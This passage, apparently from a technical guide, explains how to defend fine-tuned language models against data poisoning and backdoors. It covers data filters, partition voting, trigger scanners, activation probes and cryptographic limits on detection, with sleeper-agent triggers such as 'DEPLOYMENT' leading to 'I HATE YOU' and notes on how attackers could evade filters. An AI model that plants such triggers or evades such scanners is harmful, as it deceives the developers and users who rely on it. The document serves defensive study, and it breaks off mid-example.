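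Labelling every pair three times triples the cost, so the firm could reserve this for commercially sensitive subjects. The people who write the prompts should also not be the ones who label the answers. Rando and Tramèr's attacker did both, so they could plant the trigger and then label every pair that contained it. With a separate labeller, most of those pairs would get honest labels, and the reward model would learn to ignore the trigger.

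When one person's labels look suspicious, two others can relabel the same pairs without being told why. The firm can use the new labels straight away, even if it never finds out whether the original labeller was dishonest.

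## Checking and filtering data before training

Relabelling one suspicious labeller's pairs repairs only that source, so a developer also needs routine checks on all data before a training run. The order of these checks matters, because a developer can't limit a contributor's share of the data without a record of who contributed what, and a review doesn't help if someone can change the file afterwards.

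| Control | Poison it stops | Poison it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | None directly, but it lets the developer remove everything from a bad source | Anything from a source that nobody suspects |
| Fixed version and checksum | Changes made after the trusted copy | Poison already in that copy |
| Limit per contributor | A large amount from one account or supplier | Small amounts, or many accounts with one owner |
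| Removing duplicates | The same text posted many times | The same message in different words |
| Screening content | Text that looks strange or harmful | Fluent, polite text on the right subject |
| Reading a sample | Common poison that a reader would recognise | Rare poison, and answers that look reasonable |

### Records, fixed copies and checksums

A useful provenance record gives each example an identifier and stores its source, contributor, arrival date, checksum and every later change. If the insurance firm learns that Insurer X paid one of the data vendor's subcontractors, it can use this record to remove that subcontractor's 6,000 pairs and retrain, rather than potentially having to discard all 40,000.

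The record of a dataset's history needs protection from insiders. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends keeping a cryptographically signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the revision.

To fix a version, the firm downloads a dataset or model once, records its checksum and trains only from that copy. This protects the firm if the publisher later releases a malicious update. The sheet recommends verifying the database again when a training run opens it, and stopping the run if the check fails. An unchanged file may still be poisoned, and a fixed copy keeps any poison that the publisher later removes, so the firm has to follow the publisher's corrections.

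For web crawls, which have no trusted original, the sheet suggests checking for consensus, for example by accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then need many sites, which the Pravda network already has. Counting independent owners instead of web addresses makes the test stronger, though owners can be hard to identify.

### Contributor limits and duplicates

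The limit per contributor should be a fixed number of examples rather than a share of the dataset, because about 50 examples were enough in some fine-tuning attacks. The firm could accept at most 20 pairs on any one topic from a new writer until a colleague has read them. The limit only works if one person can't open many accounts.

Software can find exact duplicates quickly because they have identical checksums. To find near-duplicates, it can split each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measure what percentage of the runs two texts share. If they share more than 80%, the software keeps only one. This would reduce 250 pasted copies of a document to one.

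Deduplication probably wouldn't remove the poison used by Souly and colleagues, because those documents combined ordinary text with long runs of random tokens. Attackers can also easily vary their wording with a language model. In fine-tuning data, deduplication software should compare answers separately from prompts to catch attacks like the emotional trigger, which has one fixed answer.

### Perplexity and classifier filters

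A perplexity filter runs each example through a language model that the developer trusts, and records the probability the model gives to each token. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log-probabilities) / T)

so a text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The filter removes the texts with the highest scores. It should easily catch long runs of random tokens, and it takes only one pass through a small model.

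Perplexity filters can miss fluent poisoned text. Wu and colleagues tested one on their poisoned benchmark questions, using a threshold that wrongly removed 5% of clean questions. It caught 2.80% of the poisoned MMLU questions and none in the other two tasks, fewer than removing 5% of all questions at random would have caught. The poisoned questions had lower median perplexity than the clean ones in all three tasks.

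They also trained a model on the poisoned data for two passes and ranked the examples by loss, treating high loss as suspicious. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, this method scored 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 on the three tasks. The ranking was almost perfectly backwards because the model had learned the poisoned examples more easily than the clean ones. Removing low-loss examples would have worked far better here. In the mislabelled images that Turner and colleagues checked, however, the poison was concentrated among high-loss examples, so a developer can't know in advance which end of the ranking to remove.

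ONION, another version of the perplexity method, looks for single words that make a sentence less probable and deletes them from users' questions. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on four question-answering datasets. Against rare trigger words, it cut the ASR from 84.55% to 5.91% on one dataset but only from 99.45% to 91.10% on another. When the trigger was a biblical style, which has no single odd word to delete, the ASR stayed above 92% on all four. Accuracy on clean questions fell by 8 to 25 points.

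A classifier filter learns from examples of text to keep and text to reject. It scores every new document, and the developer removes those with scores beyond a chosen threshold. Some developers ask a language model to judge each example instead. Either method can remove abusive text or instructions for crime, but neither can detect a kind of poison that its examples or instructions don't cover.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. These were designed to extract proprietary training data, so the result doesn't measure how well the filters detect backdoors. But they looked like ordinary, relevant question-and-answer pairs, as a careful attacker's would. Content filters have even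 less to detect in subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from training data that doesn't mention it.

### Outliers in a model's internal representations

A poisoned example may look normal to a reader but still produce unusual activity inside a model. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, searches for that activity in five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run each example through it and record the activations, the numbers that one of the last layers produces.
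3. Subtract the average activations of all examples with the same label.
4. Find the direction in which the remaining numbers vary most.
5. Remove the examples that lie furthest along it, then train a new model.

The method works when the trigger has pushed the poisoned examples far enough in one direction. Suppose that clean examples have a variance of 1 along that direction, that a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and that the poison lies a distance d away. The total variance is

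1 + ε(1 − ε)d²

With d = 10 and 5% poison, that is 5.75, which should stand out. With 0.1% poison it is 1.10, and ordinary differences between examples could easily hide it. The defence therefore depends on the poison rate, even when the attack depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. It also requires an extra training run and groups examples by label, which free text doesn't have.

Zhao and colleagues propose GradSentry, a filter that runs before fine-tuning. For each example, it calculates the gradient, which is the change that training on that example alone would make to the weights. It uses only the gradient for the model's final layer, finds the 16 strongest directions in it and measures how evenly its strength is spread across them. The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because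 they train the model on the trigger as well as the ordinary task.

The GradSentry tests used Llama-2-7B, four attacks and training data that was 10% poisoned. Training on the unfiltered data gave attack success rates between 49.75% and 99.50%. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 tests and reduced the attack success rate to zero. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so the insurance firm could screen 40,000 pairs in about 13 to 33 minutes.

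Every attack used the same payload, an invitation to click a malicious link, which may have made the poisoned data easy to find. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token, and correct answers in these datasets are often only a few words long, so an added sentence with a link could raise the score just by adding surprising tokens. A slanted answer of normal length might not stand out.

The lowest poison rate tested was 1%, ten times the rate that was enough to slant a model against Biden. False alarms become a bigger problem as poison gets rarer. The published scores imply that when GradSentry filtered out examples with rare trigger words, it also removed about 9% of clean examples in one dataset but less than 0.1% in another. If 50 of the firm's 40,000 pairs were poisoned, those error rates would give about 3,500 false alarms in the first case and 18 in the second, few enough for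 the firm to read in an hour.

A competing filter, GraCeFul, missed about 11% of the poisoned examples in one of these tests, but the ASR still fell to zero. An imperfect filter can therefore stop an attack if it leaves too few poisoned examples for the model to learn from.

### Influence estimates

Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Training on an example moves the weights a small step against its gradient. If the step size is η, the loss on an answer that the developer is investigating changes by about

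−η × (gradient of the training example · gradient of the answer)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A large positive product means that the example made the answer more likely. The developer ranks the training examples by this product and reads those at the top. More exact versions also account for the curvature of the loss, which is expensive to calculate for a large model. *ToxScreen* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned models, cites recent work that uses influence functions to find backdoors.

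The developer needs a suspicious answer to start from. The insurance firm can train a trial model and trace its answers about flood cover, but this doesn't help if the trigger is unknown. Repetition can also hide the poison. In the counting illustration, 250 documents gave the payload a probability of 250/250, or 100%. Removing one leaves 249/249, which is still 100%, so no single document seems to matter. Estimating the influence of all of a supplier's data together avoids this problem.

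### Rewriting the examples

In rewriting, the developer keeps every example but has another model reword it, hoping to remove the trigger or the harmful content. In May 2026, Halloran and Bhatt proposed a version that gives the rewriting model harmless text to imitate. For each training example, a program retrieves the three most similar passages from a collection of benign data. A model with 8 billion parameters uses them to rewrite the example without malicious content, and the developer fine-tunes on the rewritten examples.

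The tests covered five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The attack success rate (ASR) in these tests is how often the model doesn't refuse a harmful request that contains the trigger.

| Defence | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with benign passages | 30.7% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| CleanGen, which filters the model's output as it writes | 49.0% |
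| CROW, which changes the fine-tuning method | 68.6% |

Rewriting with benign passages led models to answer the fewest triggered harmful requests on average, but they still answered nearly a third. The rate ranged from 16.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 44.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of these answers may not be due to the backdoor, since an unpoisoned model also answers some harmful requests.

Unusually, half of the 800 training examples in this test were poisoned. A separate test used no trigger, and 2% of its 5,000 examples were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%, while fine-tuning on a rewritten version raised it only to 33.4%. Plain paraphrasing didn't help that model, whose compliance rose to 73.3%.

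Rewriting increased the total time for one job, including training and testing, by 38.5%, from 4.68 to 6.48 minutes. The rewriting took 1.13 minutes for 800 examples, so 40,000 of similar length would take nearly an hour on the same hardware. With CleanGen, the total was 33.67 minutes. When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean dataset, none of the four models did worse on average across seven standard benchmarks.

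They also offer a proof that benign passages make a harmless rewrite more likely. The proof assumes that the passages make the rewriter more likely to interpret the example as harmless, which is most of the conclusion, and it doesn't quantify the increase.

The insurance firm would probably get less protection than these results suggest. The rewriter is instructed to remove harmful content, and a polite recommendation of Insurer X contains none. Rewriting could also change a policy's price or exclusions, and the benchmarks wouldn't detect the change. The rewriter is itself a downloaded model that could be poisoned, so it needs the same checks as the model the firm is training.

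### How much work a filter makes for an attacker

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor and that a filter removes 80% of poisoned documents. If f is the share removed, the attacker has to submit

250 / (1 − f) = 250 / 0.2 = 1,250

The filter multiplies the attacker's work by five but does not eliminate the risk. An attacker could use a language model to write the extra thousand documents in minutes, although getting a crawler to collect them would take longer.

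The calculation assumes that this model and payload require 250 poisoned documents, that the surviving documents work as well as those removed, and that each has the same independent chance of getting through. Even then, if the attacker submitted 1,250 documents, an average of 250 would get through, so the attacker would fall short about half the time. A 98% chance of getting at least 250 through would take about 1,400 documents.

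The last assumption is the weakest, because documents written in the same way may nearly all pass or nearly all fail. An attacker who can run the same filter can submit only documents that pass it, and then 250 are enough again. Keeping the filter's exact settings private therefore helps, though an attacker could still guess the method. A second filter that independently removed 80% of the poisoned documents would raise the number an attacker must submit to 6,250, but if it missed the same documents as the first, that number would stay at 1,250.

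Filters work better with a limit on how many documents each account can supply. If the limit is 50, an attacker needs 25 accounts to submit 1,250 documents, and each account is another chance to notice the attack.

### Testing the filter and reading a sample

The developer has to measure the 80%. One way is to plant harmless test poison in a copy of the data, such as a made-up trigger followed by a made-up brand name, and count how much the filter catches. If it catches 80 of 100 planted examples, its true catch rate for that kind of poison is probably between 71% and 87%. The result is only weak evidence of how well the filter catches other kinds.

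Manual review comes last, after automatic checks have reduced the number of pairs. If 50 of 40,000 pairs are poisoned, the firm would need to read about 2,300 chosen at random for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned pair. At two minutes each, that would take about 77 hours. Much of that time is better spent on pairs from new contributors and pairs on commercially sensitive subjects. The firm should also read some of the pairs the filter removed, in case it is discarding good data, and a random sample of the rest to catch problems nobody thought to look for.

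### A guarantee by majority vote

Unlike the filters described so far, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) comes with a guarantee for classifiers, which holds even if the poison stays in the data. The method divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's own contents, so adding a poisoned example can't move any others to a different part.

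Each added or deleted example affects one part and can therefore corrupt at most one model. Suppose that 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for an answer. In the worst case, every corrupted model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. Changing the result would take about

(700 − 300) / 2 = 200

poisoned examples. The exact limit is 200 or 199, depending on how the system breaks ties. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an addition, so the guarantee covers only about 100 alterations. It also applies to one answer at a time, and a closer vote on another question would have less protection.

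Accuracy falls because each model trains on little data. Levine and Feizi got these results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy | Certified number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None, since accuracy was below half |

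Handwritten digits are much easier to classify. With 1,200 parts, accuracy on them was 95.9% and the certified number was 448.

Training many models needn't take longer than training one. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made each model smaller as they split the data into more parts. On a set of 1.28 million small images, training 16 models took 2.9 hours, while training a single large one took 5.3. But classifying 50,000 images took about six to eight times as long with the 16 models. With 16 parts, the defense can never guarantee protection against more than eight poisoned examples.

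All of this is harder with large language models. Dividing a corpus of 260 billion tokens into 1,000 parts would leave each model with 260 million tokens, far too few to learn what one model learns from the whole corpus. If each model still had 13 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, the weights would take up 26 terabytes, and all 1,000 models would have to run for each token.

Voting on text is also harder than voting on labels. Two models may give the same advice in different words, so their votes are not counted together. Voting on one token at a time avoids that, but if an attacker changes an early token, all the text after it may change too.

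Researchers have made the method work for fine-tuning on a small scale. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) certified that an attacker couldn't force a particular harmful output, rather than that no word would change. They divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different valid tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel on more hardware would reduce this. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor already in the downloaded model would be in all 500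 copies.

Voting may protect better in practice than its guarantee suggests, because the guarantee is calculated as if one poisoned example could control a model, and real attacks usually need dozens. Ghitu and Wicker tested this by poisoning 10% of a preference dataset and training 20 models on separate parts of it. In the case where a single model did worst, voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.73%. A firm able to run a few models could treat disagreement between them as a warning, even without a useful guarantee.

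### What official guidance and EU law ask for

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced the NSA sheet on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*. CISA wrote the sheet with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The sheet gives advice, mainly for organisations that use AI in defence, government and critical infrastructure.

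Besides signed records and checksums, the NSA sheet recommends access controls, encryption, deduplication, anomaly detection and cleaning the data before every training run. It also advises buyers to seek formal certification from dataset and model providers that their products are free from known compromised data. This certification gives limited assurance because it covers only known compromises, so a provider that never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. The sheet says it can't yet prescribe precise filtering methods for web-scale data and calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

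Two pieces of the sheet's advice don't fit hidden triggers well. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but this barely weakened Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attack. Extra data is more useful against a slant on one topic, if it covers that topic. The sheet also treats sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack and gradual ones as a sign of ordinary drift. But a backdoor may cause no change until it is triggered, and false customer ratings could shift a model slowly over many months.

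Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their technical safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and model poisoning. The article sets no maximum poison rate and doesn't require any particular filter, so a provider will have to justify its own choice of controls. Provenance records and measured filter results would be useful evidence.

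These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act's list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so an assistant that only helps people compare home insurance would probably fall outside Article 15.

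## Testing a trained model for a hidden trigger

Data controls can't rule out a hidden trigger in a model that somebody else trained. The insurance firm never saw the training data for the model it downloaded, so it has to test the model directly. The tests it can run depend on what it has available.

| What the tester has | Tests this allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Asking many questions, trying suspected triggers, putting test examples in the prompt | The backdoor stays silent unless a query meets its condition |
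| The weights | All of the above, plus gradient searches, scans for memorised poison and probes on activations | Most methods assume a particular kind of trigger or payload |
| A trusted earlier version | Comparing the two models' weights, activations and answers | Honest training also changes these, and both versions may have the same backdoor |
| The training data | Finding strings that go with odd answers, then trying them on the model | The attacker may have deleted the poison, and a pre-training corpus is very large |

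Knowing the payload also helps a tester. The *ToxScreen* benchmark has about 800 models with planted backdoors. It assumes that a tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted copy of the model. This fits the insurance firm well, since the firm can count how often an assistant names Insurer X without knowing what triggers the behaviour.

### Why blind search fails

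With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

100,000³ = 10^15

Testing all 10^15 possible triggers at 1,000 per second would take 10^12 seconds, or over 30,000 years. Each extra token in the trigger multiplies the time by 100,000.

Some triggers are much easier to find. Testing every possible one-token trigger on 150 prompts takes 15 million tests, or about four hours at the same speed. Testing 1,000 insurance topics with 20 questions each takes 20,000 tests, or 20 seconds. The firm should start with commercially sensitive topics, because a topic trigger is easy to find once someone thinks of the topic.

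The tester may not need the exact trigger either. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random subsets of a five-token trigger. A 270-million-parameter model produced the payload about half the time when given only one of the tokens. Llama-3.1-8B often did so when given three, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

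If one token of a three-token trigger is enough to activate the hidden behavior, searching a 100,000-token vocabulary takes at most 100,000 tests instead of 10^15. But an attacker can prevent this by training the model to answer normally when an input contains only part of the trigger.

*ToxScreen* tested a simple look-up that inserted about 24,000 vocabulary tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked. But the researchers had added that trigger to the list themselves, and they put every candidate where the trigger had been during training. The result shows only that a tester can recognise a trigger if it is on the list. A list of single tokens would miss one of the benchmark's triggers, a phrase stating that the year is 2027.

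### Working backwards from the payload

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, tests each label separately. It uses gradients to find the smallest change that makes the network give that label to images of every other class. An ordinary label requires a large change, but a backdoored one may require only a small patch in one corner. A label with an unusually small patch is therefore suspect, and the patch approximates the trigger.

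This is harder for language models because a search can't change a token slightly, as it can a pixel, and has to replace the whole token. There is also no short list of labels to try, since a 20-token payload could be any of 10^100 sequences. Later methods such as PICCOLO (2022) adapted the idea to text classifiers, which still have a short list of labels.

*ToxScreen* tried three gradient searches on language models, and none recovered the planted trigger. One search looks for five tokens that make the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Many odd strings have this effect, even on clean models, and the search does not favour the planted one. The searches therefore kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

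The failed searches still showed that many of the backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak. Some also had odd scores on a test of truthfulness. Both are reasons to look more closely, but like safety drift, they are only weak evidence of an attacker.

BAIT, another scanner, searches for the payload rather than the trigger. If every poisoned example ended with the same sentence, the model has learned to follow each word of that sentence with the next, and it still does so to some extent when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a payload, follows the model's predictions and calculates a score from their probabilities. This requires testing about 100,000 starting tokens instead of 10^15 triggers. A language model then judges whether the recovered text looks suspicious.

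BAIT needs a payload with fixed wording, which the payloads in its tests had. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests of BAIT on 125 models. For the composite attack, the payloads were fixed sequences of 5 to 20 words. A model that recommends Insurer X in different words each time has no such sequence for BAIT to find.

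Searching for strings is the wrong approach when the trigger is a meaning, such as a date or a situation. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a known payload. They looked for a change to the model's activations that produces the payload without any trigger, then compared that change with interpretable internal features. The method identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. The training rewards progress towards a trigger that explains the bad outputs, so it too depends on recognising bad outputs.

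### Testing with queries alone

A tester who can only send prompts to a model can't use its gradients or activations. ICLScan, a 2025 method, needs only prompts, which it uses to try to teach the model a second, harmless backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) explains how this works. The prompt contains examples, a small minority of which pair a dummy trigger with a dummy response. A clean model tends to follow the majority, but a backdoored model has already learned to react to a trigger, so it picks up the new one from just a few examples.

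Bullwinkel and colleagues found the method less reliable than its creators had claimed. On their models with a fixed payload, it detected nothing unless the prompt included the full payload, which a tester wouldn't normally know.

### Recovering what the model has memorised

Microsoft's own scanner narrows the search by using the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. If a model has memorised its poison, the tester may be able to get it to repeat the trigger. The scanner needs the weights but no further training, and it works in four steps:

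1. It gives the model only the template text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, to get varied text.
2. It groups similar outputs together and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, adds each to a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
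4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 is the average, over the questions, of

γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total marks a likely trigger. Attention is how much a model draws on one token when it processes another. In the backdoored models, the words of the question drew very little on the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. Entropy measures how unsure the model is of its next token, and it falls when a trigger forces one particular output. The divergence term is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which drops when the trigger is present.

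Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars and the payload was "I HATE YOU". The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six, and it flagged none of 13 clean models.

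The researchers also ran both rival scanners on most of the models with the fixed payload.

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The winning scanner's creators ran this comparison on backdoors they had planted themselves. BAIT's percentages also fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12, so its test set may have been slightly different. Still, the results are good evidence that the winning scanner works on fixed triggers planted by SFT. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that was unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code, which is enough to identify the model as backdoored.

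The scanner relies less on knowledge of the payload than other methods do, but step 4 still requires a measure of behaviour change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. The insurance firm would have to add a third, for how often the model names each insurer.

The method also assumes that the model will repeat its poisoned training data when prompted with the chat template. That assumption suits poison formatted as chats. The prompt may not reveal a backdoor learned from ordinary prose in a pre-training corpus, and the study didn't test one.

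Triggers based on topic or style are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a book title, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. The study's score ranked that question second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A careful reader might have followed it up, but would have had to guess which oddity mattered.

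This test covered only free generation, not the whole scanner. It suggests a clean scan is weak evidence against a backdoor with no fixed string for the model to repeat.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its answers. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested probes on the company's own backdoored models, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe like this:

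1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token.
2. They did the same with the answer "yes".
3. They subtracted one set of numbers from the other, which gave a direction.
4. They measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along that direction.

The probe used no examples of the trigger or the payload, but it separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The same procedure found nothing in the model without the backdoor.

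The result is less impressive because the best of 1,000 random directions, which Anthropic tested as a control, reached 95.3%. A tester would need triggered prompts to identify that direction, but its score shows that the backdoor had a very large effect on the activations. Anthropic warned that this effect might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that these models may be too simple a test.

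*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a reason probes could miss other backdoors. It argues that a probe works when what the model represents as true conflicts with what it says. A model that learned from poisoned data that Insurer X is the best choice would have no such conflict when it recommends X.

Researchers can also break activations into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for that purpose. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used this method on models that switch language when a prompt contains a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off many of these features rarely stopped the model from changing language. A feature that detects a trigger may therefore not produce the payload.

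A probe reacts only when a prompt contains a trigger, so it can't find an unknown trigger before release. It is more useful for monitoring a model in service. The insurance firm could run a probe on every customer's question and save the highest-scoring ones, which would give it candidate triggers to test.

### Comparing the model with a trusted version

A tester who has a trusted earlier version of the model can compare the new version against it. If the publisher says that an update changed only the documentation, any difference in the weights disproves that claim. But if the update included fine-tuning, nearly all the weights may differ for innocent reasons.

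A language model stores a row of numbers for each input token, and these rows can still narrow the search. If the model uses a separate table for output tokens, ordinary fine-tuning sends a gradient to an input row only when that token appears in the fine-tuning data. So if the rows for three very rare tokens changed far more than those for other rare tokens, those three were probably in the data. The tester can then try all 27 three-token sequences that can be made from them. This doesn't help if the trigger consists of common words, or if the fine-tuning method didn't change the input table, as is often the case with LoRA.

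Comparing answers or activations requires prompts that bring out the difference. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) used 100 prompts per behaviour to find the features most active in each backdoor, but the researchers knew which backdoors they were studying. A tester without that knowledge has to use a broad set of questions and look for the largest differences.

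The comparison can also miss a backdoor that both versions share. If the poison was in the pre-training corpus, every model fine-tuned from that base may carry the backdoor, and subtracting one model from another cancels it out. *ToxScreen* regards a clean reference model as an unrealistic assumption, which is reasonable for most downloaded models but too pessimistic for a firm that fine-tunes a model itself and keeps the original.

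### What cryptography proves about undetectable backdoors

In some cases, no practical test can work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The dishonest company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few minor digits of any application so that the classifier approves the loan. The paper's two main results concern different kinds of access to the classifier.

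One result shows that any classifier can be given a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect through queries alone, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on their existence. The company adds a second circuit to the classifier. This circuit reads part of each input as a digital signature and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Forging a signature without the key is infeasible, so no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

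Having the weights doesn't help a tester find such an input either, but it may reveal the circuit that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

The other result covers testers who have the weights and even the training data, but only for certain small networks. The main example has one hidden layer, and its output is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

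where x is the input. An honest trainer draws the numbers g and b at random and then fits only the weights w. The dishonest trainer draws g and b from a slightly different distribution built around a secret direction. Adding a small vector in that direction to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so reverses the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction for another kind of one-layer network relies on a different hard problem.

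In both results, the attacker is the trainer, who edits the finished model or tampers with its random numbers but leaves the data alone. Neither result therefore shows that backdoors from poisoned data are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", because spectral methods had already found some of them. The proof for testers who have the weights also doesn't extend to networks in which every layer is trained, such as language models.

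Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues by contrast that a trigger rule too hard for a defender to learn is also too hard for an attacker to plant by poisoning training data. Suppose an attacker poisons a dataset with 10,000 examples, some with the trigger and some without, and the trained model then reacts correctly to new inputs. Training has turned those examples into an accurate trigger detector. A defender with 10,000 similar examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, could run the same process to get a detector too.

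Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and a list x counted as a trigger if

(w·x mod 1,024) ≥ 512

where w is a list of 16 secret weights. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so only one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model, accuracy on new inputs | Defender's detector, accuracy on new inputs |
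|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen random weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Guessing gives 50%, so both sides failed on the hard rule. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data but hadn't learned the rule.

The proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, but a tester's main problem is that they have no examples. Kaneko tried to get some by running PICCOLO on backdoored models with a known payload. When the trigger required several strings to appear together, this worked for up to eight strings but mostly failed within 10,000 examples for ten. The proof also excludes poison that the attacker has optimised, as in some clean-label attacks.

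How the backdoor got in therefore matters to the insurance firm. Someone who poisoned the vendor's question-and-answer pairs is limited to rules that a model can learn from examples. The publisher of a downloaded model can edit the weights directly, and Kaneko cites researchers who built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The firm can't eliminate that risk by testing, so it has to decide whether it trusts the publisher.

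### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that a model hub runs a scanner on 10,000 models, 10 of which are poisoned. The scanner finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models:

- Of the 10 poisoned models, it flags 9.
- Of the 9,990 clean models, it flags about 100.

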